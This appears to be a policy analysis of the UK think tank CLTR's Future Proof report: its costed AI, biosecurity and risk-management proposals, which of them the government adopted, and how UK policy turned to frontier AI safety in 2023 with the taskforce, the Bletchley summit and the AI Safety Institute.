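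Other proposals included a permanent "red team" to run exercises on disasters such as a major cyberattack, a Defence Software Safety Authority to regulate military AI, and a study of how to protect the electricity grid. Future Proof also asked the Treasury to lower the discount rate it uses to reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At the standard rate of 3.5 per cent, £1,000 of benefit in thirty years counts as about £356 today, which weakens the case for preventing distant disasters. The report proposed removing the part of the rate that favours the present merely because it comes first.

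### What it would all cost

| Chapter | Priced items | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Progress tracking £0.6m, technical experts £1.5m, stress-testing £0.2m | £2.3m |
| Research funding | Free computing power £35m | £35m |
| Biosecurity | One responsible body £1m, council and liaison officer £1m | £2m, plus £3m once for the prize |
| Risk management | Three lines of defence and a revised NSRA £8.3m, Defence Software Safety Authority £5m, red team £0.8m | £14.1m |
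| **Total** | | **£53.4m, plus £3m once** |

The AI chapter accounts for about 4 per cent of the yearly total. Including the computing fund raises AI's share to about 70 per cent, although the fund would also have paid for medical and climate research. The total excludes recommendations without cost estimates, including AI safety research, so it understates the spending the report recommended.

The total also probably includes about £4 million twice. The £8.3 million for the three lines of defence matches a budget of £8.26 million that Ord drew up in January 2021. Ord allotted £4.12 million to running the new structure and £4.14 million to a fund for specific measures, including tracking AI progress, hiring technical experts and running a red team, which *Future Proof* priced separately. Without the overlap, the total would be a little over £49 million a year. Chivers (2021) put it at under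 £50 million but did not explain the figure.

Ord had budgeted £538,000 a year for the Defence Software Safety Authority, but in June *Future Proof* asked for £5 million. The increase may reflect plans for a larger body, or it may be a decimal error. Either way, the prices were rough estimates that officials would have had to redo.

### Ord's proposal for an AI risk unit

Ord's evidence to the House of Lords committee is more specific than *Future Proof* about who in government would work on AI. He proposed eight Risk Ownership Units, each with two to six civil servants. One, an Artificial Intelligence Risk Unit in the business department, would work on AI safety research, track progress in the field and bring in technical experts.

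Ord estimated that this unit would need three people and cost about £260,000 a year. One senior official would lead it, and two others would coordinate with the rest of the department and with the central risk office. That office would have eleven staff, one of them working on AI policy, and the independent institute would have thirteen, including one AI expert. Five of the 48 people in the permanent structure would therefore have worked on AI, costing a little over £400,000 a year. The separate fund Ord proposed would have paid for the six officials tracking AI progress and for sixteen technical posts across government.

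He also told the peers that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This could have helped the government start quickly. But donors who wanted more attention to extreme risks would also have been helping to fund the body that judged whether the government was giving those risks enough attention.

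In January, Ord wanted a Deputy National Security Adviser to lead the system. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management*, replaced this post with a Chief Risk Officer and kept the same budget. *Future Proof* adopted the title Chief Risk Officer and the idea of small units in departments. Its main text gave an electricity grid unit as the example and did not mention that Ord had proposed one for AI. The full set of eight units appeared only in a footnote.

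### What the authors did not ask for

*Future Proof* recommended nothing that would have required an AI company to let the government examine a model before releasing it. The closest proposal was the computing fund, which researchers could have used for the "scrutiny, auditing and certification" of commercial systems. But computing power alone would not have given them access to an unreleased model, and the report did not specify who would certify systems or what would happen to one that failed.

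Future Proof's international proposals concerned extreme risks in general and did not include a summit on AI. They included a yearly meeting of countries' chief risk officers, a target for spending on prevention and an eventual treaty on risks to humanity's future. The proposed National Extreme Risks Institute has a similar name to the later AI Safety Institute, but it would have audited how government departments handled every kind of extreme risk.

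Future Proof recommended that DNA manufacturers follow screening guidelines and called for regulation if voluntary measures failed, but it proposed no equivalent rules for companies developing AI. Its examples of AI included a Go-playing program, self-driving cars and military drones. It did not discuss language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, a year earlier.

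These gaps are understandable. *Future Proof* called its list "by no means comprehensive" and limited it to what the government could do in a year. Few people outside the industry had used a powerful language model in June 2021, and ChatGPT was almost eighteen months away. But officials cannot have taken the design of the taskforce, the summit or the testing institute from this report. At most, it could have helped persuade them that AI safety deserved money and attention.

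### How people received it

Press coverage was friendly but limited. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer*, published within days of the launch, called the report "required reading" for leaders around the world and treated the chief risk officer as its most important idea. Technology investor Matt Clifford interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis for his podcast, mainly about biosecurity.

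The Future of Humanity Institute had encouraged this emphasis. Of the six key recommendations in its press release, three were about biology, two were about risk management and only one, on safety research, was about AI.

Chivers thought the AI proposals were sensible and the whole package was a bet worth making. He was "faintly sceptical" of surveys in which AI researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive and how badly it might turn out, because only about a third of those asked had replied. He argued that even if their estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe were ten times too high, the risk would still exceed 1 per cent. The estimate could be further off than that, since the people who replied may have been unusually worried about the subject.

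*Future Proof* is weaker than Chivers's article on when human-level AI might arrive. It gave 2040 as the median date from hundreds of scientists, but cited no source for officials to check. Chivers reported surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which the median researcher saw a 50 per cent chance of it by 2050. The difference does not undermine the case for preparing.

Neither Chivers nor Axios challenged the authors much. Chivers had written a book partly about existential risk and admired Ord's. The most substantial challenge came indirectly from the House of Lords committee in December 2021. The peers shared the authors' criticisms of the NSRA, but wanted the government to move away from forecasting and preventing separate risks and towards general resilience, so that the whole of society could cope with whatever happened.

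The peers' approach suits disasters that interrupt power, food or transport, because the same preparations help with many of them. It would do much less against an existential catastrophe, from which a country by definition cannot recover. Future Proof had good reason to put prevention first for those risks, though its argument depends on experts being able to identify the danger in advance.

### The paper of February 2022

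Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) reduced the proposals to two steps in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*. They wrote it after the government had published an AI strategy that mentioned long-term risks, while it was still preparing its resilience strategy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was then the director of CSER.

The version of Future Proof published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk recommended that the government first reform Britain's own system by extending the NSRA well beyond its two-year horizon, adopting the three lines of defence and creating a biosecurity centre. Britain would then encourage other countries to copy its system, starting with allies such as Australia and Japan, and work towards a treaty.

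Nine months before ChatGPT's release, CLTR and its closest academic partners repeated to ministers only two of the five AI recommendations from *Future Proof*, tracking progress and hiring technical experts. They no longer mentioned the computing fund or the separate risk units, and wrote only that some departments might need additional expertise. Their requests on AI still concerned the government's own knowledge, and none would have placed any duty on the companies building AI.

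## Which of the recommendations the government adopted

By the summer of 2023, the government had acted on parts of eleven of the nineteen recommendations in *Future Proof* and completed none of them. Most of these changes had other sponsors, and officials had started on several before the report came out in June 2021.

Saying that CLTR influenced a policy implies that the government did what CLTR had asked, did so afterwards, and did so because CLTR asked. A published document can establish the first point, and dates can establish the second. The third needs more evidence, such as a credit in the document, an official's testimony, or wording too distinctive to be a coincidence. Dates alone can mislead. The government published its new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, but Ord and colleagues noted in 2021 that ministers had already announced it.

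### The National AI Strategy

Supporters of CLTR often point to a passage near the end of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021. In it, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" it would bring. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can.

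That is the only sentence on the subject, and the next one turns to current dangers such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. But the government then promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". The Office for Artificial Intelligence would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI risks, including by evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. Officials would also work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.

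Three months earlier, *Future Proof* had recommended monitoring, expertise and infrastructure, among other things. The best evidence that CLTR influenced the strategy is that all three appear together in one short passage. The word "non-aligned" also suggests that a specialist had spoken to the drafters or was one of them.

That specialist may not have come from CLTR. The passage cites no outside work, and the strategy has no named drafters. The government credited the AI Council with "a key role" in reaching the strategy and informing its direction. Researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and the AI companies used the same vocabulary, and several of them talked to officials. CLTR is a plausible source, but only the drafts or the officials' correspondence could confirm this.

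The passage led to little action in the following eighteen months. Ministers had deferred a review of the government's approach to emerging technologies to the National Resilience Strategy, but then replaced that strategy with a shorter framework. CLTR thought AI should have featured more prominently in the framework. The government's science office began a study of long-term trends in July 2022 and later paused it.

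The notice for that study, the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022), separates acute risks from chronic ones, which it defines as challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, society or national security, and gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. Officials were still setting up the process for assessing chronic risks in February 2024. The definition fits slow changes such as job losses much better than it fits the sudden loss of control over a powerful system, which was the danger ministers had said they took seriously.

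### The Defence AI Strategy and nuclear weapons

The Ministry of Defence promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Later that summer Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

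*Future Proof* had asked the ministry to go further and keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. Under the ministry's promise, software could still filter warnings of an attack or help route orders, as long as a person made the final decision. The difference is important because most of the past near misses that worried Ord and colleagues began with false warnings. The ministry also made no public promise to stop cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems.

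The ministry's wording is closer to an American proposal, which Ord and colleagues quoted in a footnote. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the US government to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. British defence officials follow American policy closely and would have known of the commission's report without CLTR's help. CLTR may have added to the pressure, but nothing in the text of the promise shows this.

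The other military recommendations were less successful. The ministry did not adopt its allies' definition of an autonomous weapon. By 2023 it was telling peers that it had no official definition, which removed the old obstacle to international talks. It did not set up a Defence Software Safety Authority. In June 2022 it adopted a principle that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. This resembles the aim of the stress-testing proposal, but the principle did not provide for a dedicated team of testers.

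Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023 and credited it with advice that the government had adopted in its defence and biological strategies. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* claims more broadly that CLTR's research "translates into actionable government strategies". Founders Pledge has funded CLTR, and probably got much of its information about CLTR's private advice to officials from CLTR.

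On defence, Founders Pledge's claim fits the documents poorly. The ministry partly met one of the four military proposals in *Future Proof*. It said that it had developed its ethical principles for AI with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. CLTR may have given private advice on other points, in which case Founders Pledge could be right, but outsiders cannot check this.

### The peers' report and the government's reply

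The House of Lords committee on risk planning published its report on 3 December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*, and its proposals were close to CLTR's. The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer and independent of the departments it would check. It also wanted the NSRA to look further ahead and include several scenarios for each risk.

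CLTR's academic allies contributed to this. Simon Beard of CSER gave evidence on 13 January 2021 to peers including Lord Rees and Lord Browne (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021). Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, also sent the committee written evidence with a colleague (Whittlestone and Hobson, *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*). Including Ord's paper and the one from Avin and colleagues, the network supplied at least four of the 99 written submissions, and Beard and Cassidy Nelson were two of the 85 witnesses. That is a small share, but few other witnesses would have specialised in the most extreme risks. Beard spoke almost five months before *Future Proof* appeared, so the peers could have taken these ideas directly from the universities.

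In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations. It rejected two outright: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

They also wrote that they had identified many of the improvements separately, through their own pandemic reviews and a report by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending. The dates support this claim on several points, though ministers had an obvious interest in making it. For example, the review of the NSRA's method had begun before *Future Proof* came out. Several hundred people contributed to the review, including scientific advisers, academics and local emergency planners.

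### The Chief Risk Officer and the three lines of defence

The government never appointed a Chief Risk Officer. In their reply to the peers, ministers promised to consider the idea further once the Home Office's senior official had finished a review of how the government handles crises and the public inquiry into COVID-19 had reported. They worried about "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". This objection is reasonable, because a department that knows a central officer is checking its plans may take less care over them. CLTR answered that departments had already neglected their plans when nobody was checking.

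Some smaller changes went in the same direction. A new Treasury unit for improving risk management across government planned to have a head of the risk profession in place by April 2022. Its work followed two earlier reviews, by Boardman and Maude. In September 2022, according to UK Government (2023), the Cabinet Office split its emergency planning team into a Resilience Directorate for preparation and prevention and a separate unit for crises. This addressed one of CLTR's complaints, that urgent business always crowds out long-term planning.

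In its Resilience Framework, published in December 2022, the government created a Head of Resilience, promised a yearly statement to Parliament and committed to clear ownership of every risk, including catastrophic ones. James Ginns, head of risk management policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Sophie Dannreuther reviewed the framework two days later in the centre's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*. They called it a welcome first step, but noted that the government had mentioned neither the three lines of defence nor a Chief Risk Officer. They thought the Head of Resilience might do a similar job to a Chief Risk Officer if the post came with enough power.

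Ginns was blunter in Parliament on 27 March 2023. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), he told MPs and peers that their own committee had called for a Chief Risk Officer and that it "has not happened". The independent institute the Lords had wanted did not exist either, and the three lines of defence had not been adopted across government. His testimony is the strongest evidence on the subject because he had good reason to present CLTR's work as a success.

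Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission and had endorsed *Future Proof*, also gave evidence. He praised the official who ran the Resilience Directorate, but understood that she reported both to a deputy national security adviser and to the Cabinet Office's head of strategy, an arrangement he said "never inspires confidence". He doubted that she could make more senior officials in other departments take resilience seriously. By then, CLTR and its allies had persuaded two parliamentary committees that the government needed a Chief Risk Officer, but the officials who would have had to give up some control remained unconvinced.

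### How far ahead the risk assessment looks

The government changed the NSRA. The Resilience Framework (UK Government, 2022) described an assessment that would cover a longer period, use several scenarios, and look at chronic risks and the links between risks. The government announced at the same time that officials had refreshed the method earlier that year.

These documents mention "a longer timescale" without giving a number. The usual claim that the horizon grew from two years to five comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which said this applied only to "some risks". The public risk register of August 2023 later confirmed the partial change. Officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious threats still over two.

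The five-year period came from the peers, who had asked for a five-year assessment with yearly updates and a further 15-year assessment of chronic and low-likelihood risks. CLTR wanted assessments of chronic catastrophic and existential risks to look 15 to 25 years ahead. A five-year assessment made in 2022 would have stopped at 2027, and a 15-year one at 2037. Only the upper part of CLTR's range would have reached 2040, the date *Future Proof* gave for human-level AI.

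The longer horizon still gave officials more reason to plan for disasters, because a disaster that is equally likely in every year is about two and a half times as likely to occur within five years as within two. CLTR argued for this change, but so did the peers, and the review of the method was already under way. The government would probably have extended the horizon without CLTR.

### Computing power and CLTR's submissions of 2022

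The government followed its promise on research infrastructure with a review. In September 2021 the trade body techUK (2021) described a plan for the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the national research funder to examine how much computing power British researchers and organisations had. The plan became the Future of Compute Review, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sent it evidence in August 2022.

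The review reported on 6 March 2023 and recommended a national pool of specialised AI chips for researchers. In the Budget nine days later, the government committed about £900 million to this pool and a much larger general-purpose supercomputer, with most of the money for the supercomputer. *Future Proof* had asked for £35 million a year to provide computing power for AI safety research and socially useful projects, while the government mainly wanted to support science and economic growth.

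CLTR had asked for a computing fund before the government announced the review, so its request could have influenced the decision, but there were other causes too. The United States was considering the same idea, and British scientists had many reasons of their own to want faster computers.

CLTR's other submissions of 2022 came too late to affect most of the decisions described so far. Its policy proposals appeared in September, three months after the defence strategy and in the same month as the Cabinet Office's reorganisation. It gave evidence to the parliamentary inquiry into AI governance in November, but the inquiry had not reported by the following March.

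CLTR's December evidence concerned the update of the Integrated Review, which the government published in March 2023 with a new emphasis on "security through resilience". Two weeks later, Ginns told the joint committee that this phrase could lead officials to concentrate on national security and neglect other risks. If the drafters saw CLTR's evidence, they did not adopt all of it.

### The Biological Security Strategy

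The strategy of June 2023 provides the most support for Founders Pledge's claim. The government put one minister in charge of biological security and announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring officials together with academics and industry. *Future Proof* had proposed a body with the same name and a very similar purpose, modelled on the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council. Officials could therefore have arrived at the name independently, but this is still the closest match between a CLTR recommendation and a later decision.

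CLTR also pressed its case with its biosecurity proposals and its paper on pandemics while the strategy was still in preparation. Ministers had told the peers that they were consulting widely.

The government had already decided to rewrite its biological security strategy, and CLTR had much less success with its larger proposal, a national centre for biosecurity. A parliamentary committee had called for one in December 2020, and the government had declined in March 2021. *Future Proof* repeated the recommendation three months later, but the 2023 strategy created no such centre and left the work spread across several departments. Officials published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary.

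On biology, then, CLTR probably did affect some of the details. Founders Pledge's claim is reasonable in that limited sense.

### The scorecard

The table covers all nineteen recommendations, with the largest, on risk management, split in two. "Partly" includes written promises the government had not yet carried out. "Ignored" means the government published no commitment, although ministers may have discussed the idea in private.

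| Recommendation | Verdict | Government document and date | After CLTR asked? | Because CLTR asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | | | |
| Track progress in AI | Partly: a promise | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Yes | Possible |
| Bring in technical experts | Partly: a promise to assess expertise | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Yes | Possible |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Partly: human political control | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | Yes | Little evidence |
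| Stress-test AI systems | Ignored | None | | |
| Redefine autonomous weapons | Ignored | None | | |
| Provide free computing power | Partly: money committed | Budget, March 2023 | Yes | Little evidence |
| Fund AI safety research | Partly: a promise, with no sum | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Yes | No evidence |
| Set up a Defence Software Safety Authority | Ignored | None | | |
| **Risk management and planning** | | | | |
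| Improve the NSRA | Partly: five years for some risks | Resilience Framework, December 2022 | The review began before | Little evidence |
| Chief Risk Officer, three lines of defence and institute | Considered but not adopted | Reply to the peers, March 2022 | | |
| Lead on global resilience to extreme risks | Ignored | None | | |
| Create a red team | Partly: more emergency exercises | Resilience Framework, December 2022 | Yes | No evidence |
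| Lower the discount rate | Ignored | None | | |
| Evaluate the electricity grid | Ignored | None | | |
| Improve long-term forecasting | Partly: a study, later paused | Foresight project, July 2022 | Yes | No evidence |
| **Biosecurity** | | | | |
| Make one body responsible | Partly: one minister | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | Yes | Little evidence |
| Offer a metagenomics prize | Ignored | None | | |
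| Set up a leadership council and liaison officer | Partly: the council | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | Yes | Probable |
| Screen synthetic DNA orders | Partly: voluntary guidance | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Yes | Possible |
| Fund applied biosecurity research | Partly: general support | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | Yes | No evidence |

Eight of these items concern AI, and by the end of March 2023 the government had adopted none of them in full. It had taken concrete steps on two, with its promise on nuclear weapons and its money for computing power, but neither went as far as *Future Proof* had asked. It had made promises in 2021 on progress tracking, technical expertise and safety research, but had not set up a new monitoring unit, a hiring scheme or a dedicated budget. It had published no commitment on the other three.

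## How the government changed course on frontier AI in 2023

On 7 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, who had become prime minister the previous October, announced an international summit on AI safety. Ten weeks earlier, his ministers had published a plan to regulate AI with no new laws at first. Ministers originally set up the government's AI taskforce to give Britain AI capability of its own, then made safety its main job between late May and mid-June. The government turned it into a testing institute that November.

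### The order of events

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | 0 |
| 7 February 2023 | Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 69 | 69 |
| 13 March | Refreshed Integrated Review announces an AI taskforce | 34 | 103 |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 1 | 104 |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training larger models | 8 | 112 |
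| 29 March | White paper on AI regulation | 7 | 119 |
| 24 April | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | 26 | 145 |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | 30 | 175 |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | 6 | 181 |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | 8 | 189 |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | 11 | 200 |
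| 24 August | Ministers name Bletchley Park as the venue | 67 | 267 |
| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | 14 | 281 |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | 49 | 330 |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets and the government launches the institute | 6 | 336 |

The government made four of these announcements in the 55 days from 24 April to 18 June. It announced less over the summer, while officials prepared for the summit and the taskforce hired researchers.

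Officials probably wrote most of the white paper before GPT-4 came out, so it is better evidence of what ministers thought that winter than of what they thought when it was published on 29 March.

### The light-touch plan

The policy in the white paper was already eight months old. The UK government had set it out in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), where ministers said they wanted regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Only ten months before that, the National AI Strategy had acknowledged the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence, which a regulator reading the 2022 paper would probably have counted as hypothetical. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) saw the policy as an attempt to diverge from the European Union, which was then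 negotiating a detailed AI Act.

The new science department, under Michelle Donelan, combined parts of two older ministries. The government's refreshed Integrated Review gave the department's core function as putting Britain at the forefront of scientific and technological progress. The department was in a poor state to lead a rapid change of policy. Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers and MPs for *The silent coup*, an investigation in the *New Statesman*. One source told him that for months many of the department's civil servants had no office, email address or equipment. Others described a tense competition between government units for control of AI.

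The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability. The principles would have no legal force at first, and there would be no new AI regulator. Ministers expected to later introduce a duty on regulators to take account of the principles, but said they would not do so if the voluntary system worked. They also argued that placing too much legal responsibility on companies that build foundation models would hamper innovation. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that other businesses can adapt to many uses.

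In a box on risk assessment in the white paper, officials wrote a 22-word sentence committing a new central risk function to monitor "high impact, low probability" risks. They gave as examples the existential risks from artificial general intelligence and the risks AI poses to biosecurity. Critics later complained that the white paper dealt with existential risk in only those four quoted words, which was an undercount. Researchers at CSER welcomed the commitment and offered to advise on putting it into practice.

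The critics were right that the subject was marginal. Donelan's foreword mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health, but no risk on the scale of a global catastrophe. In the box, officials gave no budget or starting date for the risk function, and added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. The department had set up the function by 19 September, nearly six months later.

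### What the taskforce was first for

The idea of building national capability in large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, had come from the government's own advisers. In *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo from December 2022, the AI Council called for "national and sovereign capability" in these models and warned that Britain would otherwise hand a strategic technology to foreign companies. The council wrote to the science minister about this the same month.

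The memo discussed the dangers of disinformation from hostile states, automated hacking, bias and false answers, but not the loss of human control over AI. It suggested that public bodies become early customers of existing models, so that government purchases would help British firms grow.

By 13 March ministers had a similar plan. In the refreshed Integrated Review, the government announced a taskforce of officials and industry experts to advance Britain's "sovereign capability in foundation models" and report to the prime minister and the science secretary. Its first priority would be a mission to improve the country's AI capability. The passage did not mention safety. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that analysts hoped the taskforce would call for a British large language model, and quoted a member of the AI Council who wanted national investment in one.

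The government announced the money six weeks later, on 24 April. According to its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots in public services were due within six months. Ministers predicted faster diagnoses in hospitals and more teaching time in schools, and cited research suggesting that widespread use of such systems could triple national productivity growth.

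In the announcement, ministers also used the words "safe" or "safety" about a dozen times, often next to "reliable", and said they wanted Britain to be a global standard bearer for AI safety. Donelan went furthest, calling the safety and reliability of these systems the most valuable capability Britain could develop and promising that the taskforce would prioritise them. But her explanation was that safety would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned a catastrophe or a loss of control.

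The taskforce was therefore mainly a programme for national capability and economic growth, in which safety would help persuade people to use the technology. The AI Council's memo matches it closely, in the word "sovereign" and in the use of public purchasing to support British firms. In another paper that April, the AI Council again urged the government to increase national capability in foundation models.

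Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 under an outside chair with direct access to the prime minister. The new taskforce would also have an expert chair. This design let Sunak and the science secretary change its priorities without passing a law or moving it to another ministry.

### How safety became the taskforce's main job

The first public sign of a change came on 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In their joint statement, reproduced in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The taskforce would now "advance approaches to AI safety" that would inform international work. But Sunak still defended the white paper, and the executives also agreed to help the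 taskforce improve public services.

The statement is evidence that Sunak was willing for his government to refer publicly to existential risk eight weeks after the white paper. It does not show who raised the subject, and because it was a joint statement, the phrase may have come from the companies as easily as from his officials.

The taskforce's safety role became much more prominent when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written a yearly report on the state of AI since 2018, became its chair on 18 June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research", with a key focus on producing it before the summit. The taskforce would study the risks and advise on shared international safety standards. The government kept the £100 million budget, so money it had announced mainly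 for national capability now also paid for safety research. Hogarth later called the budget the largest sum any state had committed to the field.

The AI companies had also promised to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The promise was voluntary, but it did more for government testing of AI than anything in the white paper. Hogarth's investments in AI companies were a possible conflict of interest, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

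In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that the science department had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI when Hogarth arrived in June. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Donelan had recruited. He had three years of such experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. By 7 September the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by 30 October, with 11 partner organisations. The taskforce's expertise did grow, but total years of experience are a crude measure of it, because they do not show how many people the taskforce employed or how good they were.

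The September report also announced the new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth said the name was changed because of the potentially significant risks from the most capable models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or create biological weapons. He argued that a neutral body had to test the models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The taskforce kept its original purpose, but with a lower priority. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that it would develop safety research, strengthen British AI capability and find uses for frontier models in the public sector. They added that its new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

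Some officials began working on frontier AI earlier than the public announcements suggest. Between April and September, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted over 50 experts and reviewed existing research on the subject. In April, ministers were still presenting the taskforce as a way to increase growth. The office may have started with a broader question and narrowed it after Sunak announced the summit, so the April date does not prove that ministers had already changed their minds.

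### The summit and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before a meeting with President Biden in Washington. He planned to gather governments, companies and researchers in Britain that autumn to agree on how to evaluate the most significant risks from AI. The announcement still described the taskforce as a way to build and adopt safe AI, so the government had decided on a safety summit before it publicly refocused the taskforce on safety.

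The summit plans then narrowed. According to Bletchley Park's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023), ministers announced on 24 August that the wartime codebreaking centre would be the venue and that the talks would focus on frontier AI. In early September they published five objectives, starting with a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI. Bias and privacy, which had dominated earlier British discussions of AI ethics, were not among them.

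Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November, referred to potentially catastrophic harm. Some AI developers also made safety commitments, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists both results as foundations for the next summit.

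Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee on 2 November, gave its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. She gave three reasons for the state to do this work:

- AI companies tested their own models, but to no common standard.
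- Only governments could run some of the tests that involve national security, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge.
- Ministers could not regulate AI well until they understood it better.

But AISI was not a regulator, and Donelan wrote that it would support the approach in the white paper. Ministers had also postponed their reply to the white paper's consultation until after the summit, and published it only in February 2024. The government had changed its spending, staffing and diplomacy in 2023, but its policy on regulation was almost unchanged, and AI companies in Britain had no new legal duties after the summit.

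### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters

Several things besides the groundwork could have caused this change, and ChatGPT is the easiest to link to a specific decision. Ministers named it, along with Google's rival chatbot Bard, when they announced the taskforce in March 2023. The AI Council wrote its memo within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But at first ministers and the council mostly treated ChatGPT as evidence that Britain was falling behind, so it explains the taskforce better than the move to safety.

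OpenAI released GPT-4, its more powerful model, a day after the government announced the taskforce, so it cannot have prompted that decision. It could have influenced policy from April onwards, and it was the model campaigners had in mind that spring, but ministers did not mention it in their announcements of 24 April, 24 May, 7 June or 18 June. It probably affected policy through the public alarm that followed its release.

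On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which later gave CLTR a grant, published the first open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came out a week before the white paper, too late to change it much, and the British government did not call for a pause.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May had a clearer effect. The American non-profit published a single sentence, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the question very carefully. Eight days after the statement, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning among the reasons for acting. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*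 (2023) described policymakers at the time of the announcement as "in a state of panic".

Sunak had discussed existential threats with the company heads six days before the extinction statement came out, so it cannot have introduced him to the idea. Officials also probably did not plan an international summit in the eight days between the statement and the summit's announcement. Sunak had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima in May, and the government said they had agreed to take a common approach. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify and may have affected how Sunak presented it.

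### Company leaders and advisers in Downing Street

The heads of AI companies had unusually direct access to Sunak. Their meeting with him on 24 May is on the public record, and officials' later accounts suggest that the contact began earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both gave supportive quotes for the summit announcement.

According to Dunn, an important link was Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked in Silicon Valley with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. De Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing fake recording of the prime minister's voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak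 that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

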